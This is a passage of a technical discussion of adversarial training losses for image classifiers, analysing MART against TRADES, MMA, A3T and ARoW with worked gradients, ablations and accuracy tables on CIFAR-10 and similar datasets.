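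The formula also leaves x′ ambiguous. Because the risk only counts mistakes, every misclassified point in the ball is equally bad, including the clean image when it is misclassified, and choosing the clean image as x′ makes the extra term zero. The ambiguity disappears only when a smooth loss replaces the count and ranks those points. This gap is small, but it shows that the risk is more a guide to designing the loss than a theoretical foundation for it. Wang and colleagues prove no result about the risk comparable to the upper bound behind TRADES.

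### Boosted cross-entropy

Wang and colleagues replace the indicator 𝟙(h(x′) ≠ y) with boosted cross-entropy, which adds the margin term $-\log(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x'))$ to the natural choice, the cross-entropy on the attacked image used in standard adversarial training. They add this term because attacked images make the decision boundary more complicated, which they argue calls for a stronger classifier.

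Suppose that a network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.4. The prediction is correct if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has 0.5. Cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases. Boosted cross-entropy adds a margin term, which is 0.07 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, for totals of 0.99 and 1.61.

With only two classes, 1 minus the probability of the wrong class is the probability of the right one, so adding the margin term doubles the cross-entropy. The same is nearly true with ten classes whenever one wrong class has almost all of the remaining probability.

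Boosted cross-entropy also has a property that the KL term of TRADES lacks. If the prediction at x′ is wrong, the true class is no more probable than its strongest rival. The product of p_y(x′) and 1 minus the rival's probability is then at most 1/4, so the loss is at least log 4, or 1.39. A MART loss below that value therefore rules out a mistake at x′. (It does not rule out mistakes at points of the ball that PGD fails to find.)

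Robey and colleagues pointed out that cross-entropy can be higher for a hesitant correct answer than for a confident wrong one, and boosted cross-entropy has the same problem. In their example, it is 2.31 for the correct answer and 1.43 for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues describe the boost as a simple choice that worked well. They do not claim that it is the best choice, and they say that other boosted losses could also work.

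### The KL term and its soft weight

The KL divergence replaces the indicator 𝟙(h(x) ≠ h(x′)), as it does in TRADES. That leaves 𝟙(h(x) ≠ y), which switches the penalty on for misclassified images. Wang and colleagues replace this with the soft weight 1 − p_y(x). The full loss, averaged over n training images, is

$$L_{\text{MART}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x_i'),y_i\big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

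The soft weight depends on the model's confidence in the true class, which is not quite the same as correctness. With ten classes, an image can be correctly classified at a probability of 0.3 if every other class is lower, and its weight is then 0.7. An image at 0.45 is misclassified if another class has 0.5, yet its weight is only 0.55. The weight also ignores the effect of an attack, so an image at 0.95 has a weight of 0.05 even if the attack completely reverses the prediction. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, use vulnerability to attack as the criterion instead and give a theoretical motivation for it.

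Whether gradients flow through the weight affects what the network learns. The reasoning in the MART paper implies that they do. Wang and colleagues reject a hard condition because training cannot optimise it directly, and they say that the soft decision "can be jointly learned". By the product rule, the gradient of the weighted penalty then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\Big[(1-p_y(x))\,\mathrm{KL}\Big] = (1-p_y(x))\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_y(x)$$

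The first part makes the two predictions more alike. The second raises the probability of the true class on the clean image, and it is the only part of the MART gradient that compares the clean prediction with the true label. (Boosted cross-entropy uses only the attacked image, and the KL divergence does not use the label.) An implementation that treated the weight as a constant would lose the second part, which favours natural accuracy. Its effect is strongest where the attack changes the prediction most, and it vanishes where the prediction is stable.

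### One training step

For each batch of images, MART training proceeds as follows:

1. Shift every pixel value of each image x by a random amount between −ε and ε, to get a starting point x′.
2. Take 10 steps of PGD from x′, each of size ε/4, with the cross-entropy CE(p(x′), y) as the loss that the attack increases.
3. Compute the network's predictions on x and on the final x′, insert both into the MART loss, and update the weights to reduce it.

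Steps 1 and 2 are the attack used in standard adversarial training. MART also computes the KL term at the point this attack finds, without a separate search for the highest divergence. The attack does not use boosted cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues note that other attack losses could also be used.

In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the attack reduces the probability of cat from 0.60 to 0.30, which gives a boosted cross-entropy of 2.40. With a KL divergence of 0.19, a weight of 0.40 and λ = 5, the penalty adds 0.38, for a total of 2.78. The gradient through the weight pulls the clean probability of cat upwards with a strength of 0.94 (λ times the KL divergence), compared with 1.67 for the plain cross-entropy on the clean image that TRADES uses.

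If the true label were dog, the network would misclassify the clean image, and MART's attack, which tries to maximise the cross-entropy, would end at the opposite corner of the ball, where the probability of cat is 0.84. The KL divergence there is 0.16, below the maximum of 0.19 at the other corner. The KL term in MART therefore measures how far the prediction moves at the point the attack finds, which can be less than the largest change possible within the ball.

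### Removing and replacing parts of the loss

Wang and colleagues tested the design with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using λ = 6, PGD-10 for training and PGD-20 for testing. They trained for about 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 75 and 90. As in the split experiment, they report the results as curves of robust accuracy. The paper's benchmark runs use a different learning rate, weight decay and λ, so the ablations do not show exactly how much each part of the loss contributes to the benchmark figures.

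Removing the soft weight, the KL term, or both lowered robust accuracy significantly. The weight improved robust accuracy by a roughly constant amount throughout training. The KL term helped mainly after epoch 80, when it limited robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness that often occurs late in adversarial training.

The experiment that removes the weight has a confound. Every weight is below 1, so removing it while keeping λ at 6 makes the KL penalty stronger on every image, and much stronger on images that the network classifies confidently. The loss of robustness might come from spreading the penalty evenly, as Wang and colleagues suppose, or from penalising too much. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tuning λ again for the unweighted version.

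Replacing boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to insufficient learning. Here, too, the replacement changes the balance of the loss, because the boost can nearly double the main term and removing it makes the penalty relatively heavier. The heavier penalty is probably not the whole explanation, because MART's robustness depended little on λ, the penalty's weight.

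When Wang and colleagues computed the boosted cross-entropy on clean images instead of attacked ones, the network overfitted severely late in training. This variant resembles TRADES, since it fits the label on the clean image and relies on the KL term for robustness. The overfitting suggests that training directly on attacked images is an important part of MART, separate from its treatment of misclassified examples. Using attacks that increase the KL divergence, as TRADES does, brought no benefit. This agrees with the split experiment, in which the choice of attack mattered little for misclassified images.

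Another test applied the boosted cross-entropy to all the training images and the weighted KL term to 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Robust accuracy rose steadily with that percentage, which shows that applying the KL term to more images helps. Wang and colleagues say the result verifies the benefit of treating correct and misclassified examples differently, but the test doesn't support that, because they chose the images at random and each share contained both kinds. An unweighted KL term might well have produced the same pattern. A more direct test would have applied the term only to the misclassified images and then only to the correct ones. They ran that test on the small network but not on ResNet-18.

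Finally, they varied λ in MART and the corresponding weight β in TRADES from 0.5 to 50. MART was more robust at every value, and its robustness varied less across the range. Part of this stability follows from the form of the two losses. As its weight approaches zero, MART becomes adversarial training with boosted cross-entropy, which is already robust, while TRADES becomes ordinary training on clean images, which is not robust at all. TRADES is therefore bound to look worse at very small values. The comparison is more informative at moderate and large values, where MART is still ahead. However, the curves show only robust accuracy, and a large weight could lower natural accuracy while leaving robustness unchanged.

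### Max-margin training, a hard split

Before MART, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training in *MMA Training*. Their method sorts each batch into correctly classified and misclassified images and trains on the two groups differently. Wang and colleagues call it the most relevant earlier work.

The margin of an image is the length of the shortest perturbation δ* that makes the network misclassify it. In the cat-and-dog example, moving both pixels by 0.01 in the worst direction reduces the cat logit from 0.4 to 0, so the margin is 0.01. Standard adversarial training attacks this image at the full radius of 0.031, well past the decision boundary, while MMA attacks it at the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove that a gradient step of suitable size that lowers the loss at that point enlarges the margin. If the attack radius is fixed and larger than the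 margin, training can lower the loss at the edge of the ball while moving the boundary closer to the image.

No efficient method finds the shortest perturbation exactly, so MMA approximates it. It runs PGD at a radius stored for each image from its previous attack, and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. The loss for one image depends on a threshold d_max, beyond which MMA no longer tries to enlarge the margin:

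$$\ell_{\text{MMA}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) & \text{if } x \text{ is misclassified}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x+\delta^*),y) & \text{if } x \text{ is correct with a margin below } d_{\max}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) & \text{if } x \text{ is correct with a larger margin}\end{cases}$$

Ding and colleagues added the clean loss on correctly classified images because, without it, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD struggled to find δ*. Wang and colleagues omit this term when they list the MMA loss beside their own in a table.

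MMA treats each image as either correctly classified or misclassified, and the network gets no gradient from that condition, while MART's weight varies continuously with the probability of the true class. MMA also gives each image its own attack radius, while MART uses the same ε for all images. Unlike MART, MMA trains on misclassified images without attacking them.

In the split experiment, leaving misclassified images unperturbed was the most harmful change. This is only indirect evidence against MMA, because the experiment fixed the group in advance and left the same 6,500 images unperturbed throughout training, whereas MMA sorts the images again in every batch. Once the network learns to classify an image correctly, MMA starts to attack it, so only images that the network never learns stay unperturbed throughout.

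Ding and colleagues also have evidence that standard adversarial training neglects difficult images. They tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, this time measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length. After standard adversarial training with a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a threshold of 3.0. Standard training also pushed some other margins above 2.5. These results support the premise, shared by MMA and MART, that difficult images need separate treatment. However, they concern training images and do not show how much separate treatment improves test robustness.

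On the test set, the gain at the usual radius was small. Ding and colleagues attacked each network with 320 PGD attacks, some computed on the network itself and others transferred from other networks, and counted an image as robust only if it survived all of them:

| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
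| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

At 8/255, the best MMA network beats standard adversarial training by less than a point and is almost 6 points behind TRADES. It does better at 16/255, which fits MMA's design for resisting attacks of unknown size. The comparison with TRADES is loose because Ding and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' released network instead of training their own. Ding and colleagues regard the two ideas as compatible and suggest combining them.

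The choice of d_max may also explain part of MART's reported advantage over MMA. Wang and colleagues set it to 12/255 for their CIFAR-10 MMA baseline. At the radius of 8/255 that they tested, this is the least robust of the three MMA settings in the table, almost 4 points below 32/255. MART's reported lead over MMA under PGD-20 is about 7 points. If d_max makes a similar difference on their network, setting it to 32/255 would remove about half of that lead.

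## What each loss does to correct and misclassified examples

The KL term ignores the true label, so each loss needs another term to pull the network towards the correct answer on images it misclassifies. That term acts on the clean image in TRADES and on the attacked image in MART, where it is much stronger. This difference affects where the decision boundary ends up and how many clean images the network gets right.

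### Two inputs, term by term

Suppose a network has three classes and β = λ = 6. The probabilities below list the true class first. The network classifies input A correctly, with probabilities of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) on the clean image and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) on the attacked one. It misclassifies input B, with (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) on the clean image and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) on the attacked one. For simplicity, the example uses the same attacked predictions for both losses, although in practice TRADES and MART use different attacks and the predictions would differ slightly.

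The KL divergences are

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.60} + 0.07\ln\tfrac{0.07}{0.30} + 0.03\ln\tfrac{0.03}{0.10} = 0.365 - 0.102 - 0.036 = 0.227$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.10} + 0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.85} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.05} = 0.139 - 0.136 + 0.069 = 0.072$$

The rest follows from the two formulas (totals are rounded after adding):

| Term | Input A (correct) | Input B (misclassified) |
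|---|---|---|
| TRADES: cross-entropy on the clean image | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| TRADES: penalty, 6 × KL | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| TRADES: total | 1.47 | 2.04 |
| MART: boosted cross-entropy on the attacked image | 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87 | 2.30 + 1.90 = 4.20 |
| MART: penalty, 6 × KL × (1 − p_y) | 1.36 × 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.43 × 0.80 = 0.35 |
| MART: total | 1.00 | 4.55 |

The TRADES loss is 1.4 times as large on B as on A, and the MART loss is 4.5 times as large. The TRADES penalty falls from 1.36 on A to 0.43 on B because the attack moves B's prediction less. The MART penalty rises from 0.14 to 0.35, which is the purpose of the soft weight. This rise accounts for only 0.21 of the 3.54 difference between MART's losses on A and B, and boosted cross-entropy accounts for the other 3.33.

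The soft weight never exceeds 1, so it can only reduce the penalty. Here it takes 1.23 off the penalty on A and 0.09 off the penalty on B. Compared with an unweighted penalty, MART mostly removes smoothing from images that the network already classifies with confidence, rather than adding smoothing on misclassified images.

### Gradients on the logits

Training responds to the gradient of a loss, so the size of the loss alone can mislead. Write p for the clean prediction, q for the attacked prediction, and z and z′ for the logits behind them. The attacked logits enter the KL divergence only through −Σ p_k log q_k. The derivative of log q_k with respect to z′_j is 1 − q_j if k = j and −q_j otherwise, so the sum simplifies to

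$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j$$

Cross-entropy on the attacked image uses the label in place of the clean prediction, so its gradient is q_j − 1 for the true class and q_j for every other class. The margin term in boosted cross-entropy adds q_m to the gradient for the most probable wrong class m, and −q_m q_j/(1 − q_m) for each other class j.

The KL divergence also depends on the clean logits:

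$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_j} = p_j\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

The next table gives the gradient for the true class's logit, including the factor of 6. A negative number means training raises the logit.

| Term | Acts on | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES: KL penalty | attacked logit | −1.80 | −0.60 |
| TRADES: KL penalty | clean logit | +0.96 | +0.75 |
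| TRADES: cross-entropy | clean logit | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| MART: boosted cross-entropy | attacked logit | −0.66 | −1.47 |
| MART: weighted KL penalty | attacked logit | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| MART: weighted KL penalty | clean logit | −0.03 | +0.53 |

On the attacked image, TRADES pulls the true class up three times as hard for A (1.80) as for B (0.60), while MART pulls harder for B (1.95) than for A (0.84). Boosted cross-entropy accounts for about three quarters of MART's extra pull for B, and the weighted penalty accounts for the rest. The soft weight therefore matters somewhat more for the gradients than one would expect from the loss values.

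In both losses, the KL penalty pushes down the true class on B's clean image, because making the clean prediction worse is one way to make it agree with the adversarial one. In TRADES, the cross-entropy on the clean image (−0.80) barely outweighs this push (+0.75). In MART, only the gradient through the soft weight opposes it, contributing −0.07, which is already included in the table's +0.53.

The clean and attacked images are nearly identical and pass through the same weights, so an update usually moves both sets of logits in the same direction. If both moved by exactly the same amount, their gradients would add up. On the correctly classified image A, the two losses would then pull the true class up about equally, with a strength of 0.94 for TRADES and 0.86 for MART. On the misclassified image B, MART would pull more than twice as hard, at 1.42 compared with 0.65 for TRADES.

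### Smoothness around a wrong answer

Suppose training makes the network perfectly smooth around input B, so that it outputs (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) at every point of the ball. The KL term and its gradient are then zero in both losses, although the network gives the wrong answer everywhere. TRADES still has the cross-entropy on the clean image, which is 1.61 and pulls the true class up with a strength of 0.80. In MART, the boosted cross-entropy is 2.81 and pulls the true class up with a strength of 1.27. Both losses therefore still correct a stable mistake, but only through their cross-entropy terms.

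The KL term can even work against correcting B. In TRADES, its gradients on the clean and attacked logits for B's true class add up to +0.15, so when both sets of logits move together, the term pushes the true class lower. This happens because a fixed difference between clean and attacked logits changes the probabilities less when the network is more certain. The term can therefore shrink if the network becomes more certain of whatever it already predicts, which is the right class for A (where the sum is −0.84) and the wrong class for B. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) object to TRADES on these grounds in *A3T*. They argue that its penalty reinforces correct and incorrect predictions alike and so lowers accuracy on new images, and they extend the objection to the KL term in MART. In this example, the effect on B is small compared with that of the cross-entropy.

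A decomposition of the KL loss shows the same conflict. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL loss is equivalent to the sum of a weighted mean square error and a cross-entropy with soft labels, meaning labels that spread probability over several classes. Both parts are visible in the gradients above. On the attacked logits, the gradient q_j − p_j is that of a cross-entropy whose label is the clean prediction. For input B, this "label" assigns 70% to the wrong class. On the clean logits, the gradient can be rewritten as

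$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j\,p_k\Big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\Big]$$

which is the gradient of a squared error between the logit gaps on the two images, with each pair of classes weighted by p_j p_k. For input A, the attack changes the gap between the true class and its main rival by 1.86, and the weight of that pair is 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.063. For B the change is only 0.89, but the weight is 0.14. This is why the penalty pushes down the clean logit of B almost as hard as that of A, even though the attack does less to B.

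In knowledge distillation, where one network learns from the fixed outputs of another, the squared-error part has no effect, because the logits it would adjust belong to the fixed network. In TRADES the same network produces both predictions, so both parts are active. Cui and colleagues changed the loss so that the squared error always contributes, and added information about whole classes. A later version of the work, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), keeps both changes and adds a smoother weight function, which makes training converge more easily. It presents the class information as a way to reduce bias from individual samples. Misclassified images are an obvious source of such bias, since the weights p_j p_k and the soft label both come from a wrong prediction. The paper claims state-of-the-art robustness for the combined changes, which supports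 the new loss as a whole but does not show how much of the gain comes from correcting the treatment of misclassified images.

### How far the boundary has to move

An attack that raises the cross-entropy of a misclassified image moves it deeper into the wrong region. Suppose the true label in the earlier cat-and-dog example is dog. The clean image has a cat logit of 0.4, so the boundary is 0.01 away on each pixel. The attack raises the cat logit to 1.64, which puts the boundary 0.041 away. The cross-entropy in TRADES requires the clean image to be classified correctly, so the boundary has to move by 0.01. MART and standard adversarial training require the attacked image to be classified correctly, so the boundary has to move about four times as far, and any cat images in between are then misclassified.

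Altinisik and colleagues consider this a cause of overfitting in adversarial training. Large networks are flexible enough to bend the boundary around a single difficult image, and the attack makes the necessary bend larger. Their method, A3T, computes the attack using the network's predicted label instead of the true label. For a correctly classified image, the two labels are the same, so the attack doesn't change. For a misclassified image, the attack lowers the probability of the wrong prediction and moves the image towards the boundary. Training then applies cross-entropy with the true label, as usual. They prove that, for a linear model with two classes, this attack never leaves the image further from the boundary than the standard attack does.

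In the cat-and-dog example, A3T moves the image across the boundary, to a point where the probability of dog is 0.70. The cross-entropy there is 0.36, compared with 0.91 on the clean image and 1.82 at the standard attack's corner, so A3T trains on an easier example than the clean image.

Altinisik and colleagues compared the methods with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. They replaced the boosted cross-entropy in MART with the plain version, to isolate the treatment of misclassified images:

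| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20, best checkpoint | PGD-20, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% |
| MART with plain cross-entropy | 84.24% | 56.27% | 52.22% |
| A3T | 88.98% | 54.59% | 52.39% |

A3T has 4.7 points more natural accuracy than this version of MART. It is 1.7 points less robust at the best checkpoint and about equally robust at the last. It also beats standard adversarial training on every measure, which seems to conflict with the idea that misclassified images need especially strict treatment. The split experiment behind MART supported that idea, but it is only indirect evidence here because A3T, like MMA, re-sorts the images during training.

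The results under AutoAttack are harder to interpret because the two measurements of MART differ. Altinisik and colleagues report 52.07% for A3T and 55.69% for the released MART network, with its boosted loss. Yang and colleagues trained MART on the same architecture and measured 51.84%, which would put it level with A3T. Robust accuracy still fell by 2.2 points late in A3T training, and Altinisik and colleagues conclude that the treatment of misclassified examples is not the main cause of robust overfitting.

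A recent theorem suggests that robustness does not by itself require a badly distorted decision boundary. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems in which the classifier may be any region of the input space and training minimises the probability of a mistake somewhere in the ε-ball around an input. It compares the boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the Bayes-optimal one. The distance between them is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. Both results assume that the two class densities cross cleanly at the boundary.

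When training counts mistakes, as in this setting, an image on the wrong side of the boundary adds 1 to the loss however far away it is, so training can leave it misclassified. By contrast, the cross-entropy in TRADES has no upper limit, and the boosted cross-entropy in MART grows about twice as fast on confident errors, so a few images that stay misclassified can keep shifting the boundary towards them. Limited data may also distort the boundary. Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite samples, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of input values. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, that number would have more than 6,900 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images.

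### The cost in natural accuracy

MART loses natural accuracy, and its lack of a clean cross-entropy term seems to be only part of the reason. An attack that raises the loss ends at a point where the cross-entropy is at least as high as on the clean image, so lowering it there also limits the clean loss. Standard adversarial training has no clean cross-entropy term either, and it often does well on clean images.

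Yang and colleagues trained networks with all three methods, three times each. They used WideResNet-34-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-18 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing).

| Natural accuracy | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.02% | 85.86% | 83.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.20% | 62.23% | 59.76% |
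| SVHN | 92.75% | 91.62% | 91.64% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.25% | 91.92% | 92.14% |

MART is about 2.5 points below TRADES on both CIFAR datasets and level with it on the other two, where networks misclassify fewer images. MART also used a different weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small) on CIFAR-10, because it worked poorly with the usual one. On CIFAR-100 all methods used the same weight decay, and the gap remained.

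MART's drop in accuracy relative to standard adversarial training must come from the two things it adds, the boost and the weighted KL penalty. The penalty is probably responsible for more of the drop, because the network that Altinisik and colleagues trained without the boost has a natural accuracy of 84.24%, still 3 points below their figure for standard adversarial training. This agrees with the gradients on input B, where the penalty pushes the clean logit of the true class down and almost nothing in MART pushes it back up. Measuring natural accuracy in a run with the boost but no penalty would settle the question better than this comparison across papers.

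### Which examples deserve more weight

Some misclassified images may not be worth training on. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied atypical images, which look unlike most others in their class. They identify these by a memorisation value, which measures how much the probability that a network classifies an image correctly falls when the image is left out of the training set. About 40% of the CIFAR-100 training images have a value above 0.15. They ran standard adversarial training for 200 epochs and tracked accuracy on the test images that depend on these atypical training images. Natural accuracy on this group rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10%, even though the networks learned to classify most of the attacked atypical training images.

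Xu and colleagues then removed the atypical images from the training set. On typical test images, a ResNet-18 trained without them reached 92% natural and 52% robust accuracy, compared with 85% and 44% when trained with them. Accuracy rose despite the smaller training set, which is stronger evidence that the atypical images do harm. They attribute the harm to images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to classify this image and everything near it as a plate will have trouble with real apples.

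Atypical and misclassified images are overlapping but different groups, and these experiments did not use MART. However, an image that looks like another class is likely to stay misclassified for much of training, and MART would weight it heavily throughout that time. The soft weight gives some protection later, because once the network has memorised the image, the true class has a probability near 1 and the KL penalty almost disappears. The boosted cross-entropy on the attacked version remains.

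Yang and colleagues give more weight to images that are vulnerable to attack, whether or not the network classifies them correctly when clean. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), rests on a bound for any number of classes:

$$R_{rob} \le R_{nat} + \Pr\big[h(X) \neq h(X') \text{ and } p_Y(X') < \tfrac12\big]$$

Here h is the predicted class, and X′ is a point of the ball where the prediction changes, if there is one. The bound holds because, if the network classifies the clean image correctly and an attack changes the prediction, the new prediction is wrong, so the true class cannot have a probability above 1/2 at X′. With two classes, the condition on p_Y(X′) removes the double counting in the TRADES bound, and the new bound equals the robust error.

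To get a loss, Yang and colleagues replace the condition with 2(1 − p_y(x′)) and the change of prediction with the KL divergence:

$$\text{ARoW:}\quad \mathrm{CE}_{LS}(p(x),y) + 2\lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The subscript stands for label smoothing, which moves a little of the label's probability to the other classes. As with TRADES, the KL divergence breaks the bound, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also derived a second bound that leads to the opposite of MART's weight, p_y(x) instead of 1 − p_y(x), and called the resulting method CoW (confidence weighted regularisation). With a common factor of 6, the four penalties on the two inputs are:

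| Method | Weight on the KL term | Penalty on input A | Penalty on input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| MART | 1 − p_y(x) | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| ARoW | 1 − p_y(x′) | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| CoW | p_y(x) | 1.23 | 0.09 |

The cleanest test of such a weight compares ARoW with TRADES when neither uses label smoothing, since both then have the same main loss. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the weight raised natural accuracy from 85.86% to 86.83%, and robust accuracy from 56.79% to 58.34% under PGD-20 and from 54.31% to 55.01% under AutoAttack. These are averages of three runs, with standard errors between 0.08 and 0.16 points. The weight also makes the average penalty smaller, but that is unlikely to explain the gain, because ARoW stayed ahead when Yang and colleagues varied the penalty strength in both methods.

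Under PGD-10, ARoW kept 166 more of the 10,000 test images robust than TRADES did. All but 5 of these came from images for which a network from standard adversarial training gave the true class a probability below 0.7 under attack. Natural accuracy on the weakest class also rose, from 67.10% to 74.51%.

CoW was also more accurate than MART, scoring 88.53% on natural images against MART's 83.17%. Under the most damaging of AutoAttack's four attacks, CoW's accuracy was 54.79% and MART's was 51.28%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that MART's weight is suboptimal. The inference is weak because CoW also trains on clean images with label smoothing, while MART uses boosted cross-entropy on attacked images, and either change could explain the difference.

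For the same comparison, they also sorted the test images by the probability that the reference network gave the true class on the *clean* image. Below 0.5, a range that includes every image the reference network misclassifies, MART kept 78 images robust under AutoAttack and CoW kept 62. Above 0.7, MART kept 4,958 and CoW 5,072. MART's emphasis on difficult images appears to help on them, but they make up only 78 of its 5,358 robust images. Nearly all robust accuracy comes from images that a network already classifies with confidence, and MART applies the least smoothing to these.

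Weighting examples by vulnerability does not always improve robustness. Geometry-aware reweighting (GAIRAT) gives images closer to the boundary larger weights in the main loss, but its apparent gains did not hold under stronger attacks. ARoW leaves the main loss unweighted and changes only the penalty. It still outperforms TRADES under AutoAttack, though by about half as much as under PGD-20.

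## Robust accuracy reported against projected gradient attacks

The first evidence for both losses was robust accuracy under PGD-20, published in 2019 for TRADES and in 2020 for MART. Stronger attacks have since lowered these figures, which are now mainly of historical interest. The reported advantages also depended on when training stopped and on settings unrelated to either loss.

### TRADES against standard adversarial training

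Zhang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and attacked them with PGD, using steps of 0.003:

| Network | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | – |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |

With β = 6, TRADES gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy over standard adversarial training and lost 2.4 points of natural accuracy. With β = 1, it was more accurate on both measures, which could not happen if the two losses only picked different points on the same trade-off curve. Either TRADES offers a better trade-off, or the networks differed in something besides the loss. The second explanation is plausible because the standard network seems to be the one Mądry and colleagues trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own version for another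 test, its natural accuracy was 85.49%.

Using fifty times as many attack steps lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, so PGD-20 was already close to this attack's limit. An attack with a different loss or search method might still lower accuracy further.

Zhang and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. Under perturbations from an ordinarily trained network, the network from standard adversarial training had 84.39% accuracy and the β = 1 TRADES network had 87.60%. Each figure is about one point below that network's natural accuracy, so TRADES leads almost entirely because it classifies more clean images correctly. Under perturbations computed on each other, the standard adversarially trained network had 66.00% accuracy and the TRADES network had 70.14%, and most of this gap also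 comes from the difference in natural accuracy.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and a 40-step attack, the two methods were level, at 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for standard training.

The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge tested TRADES against attacks designed by other teams. The organisers ran the five best attack programs, which could see only the predicted labels, against each defence. They scored each defence by the average Euclidean size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. The TRADES entry came first out of about 2,000 submissions, 11.41% ahead of the runner-up. The method therefore held up against outside attacks, but competing teams also choose their own networks and data augmentation, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

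### What a larger β costs

To measure the trade-off directly, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested them with PGD-20. Seven of the ten are shown here:

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
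| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each point of natural accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is about 4.2 points between β = 0.1 and β = 1, 1.6 points between 1 and 3, and less than half a point between 3 and 5. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers natural accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.39, a gain about as large as the spread that Zhang and colleagues report for the robust figures.

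"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" describes TRADES as not very sensitive to β. That is fair for robust accuracy at the upper end of the sweep, but someone who cares about natural accuracy has good reason to choose a value nearer 2 than 6. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

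### MART against TRADES

Wang and colleagues compared five training methods on ResNet-18. One of them, Dynamic, is standard adversarial training with a rule that controls how thoroughly the attack searches at each stage.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.44% | 61.89% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| MMA | 84.76% | 62.08% | 48.33% | 45.77% |
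| Dynamic | 83.33% | 62.47% | 49.40% | 46.94% |
| TRADES | 82.90% | 62.82% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 65.65% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

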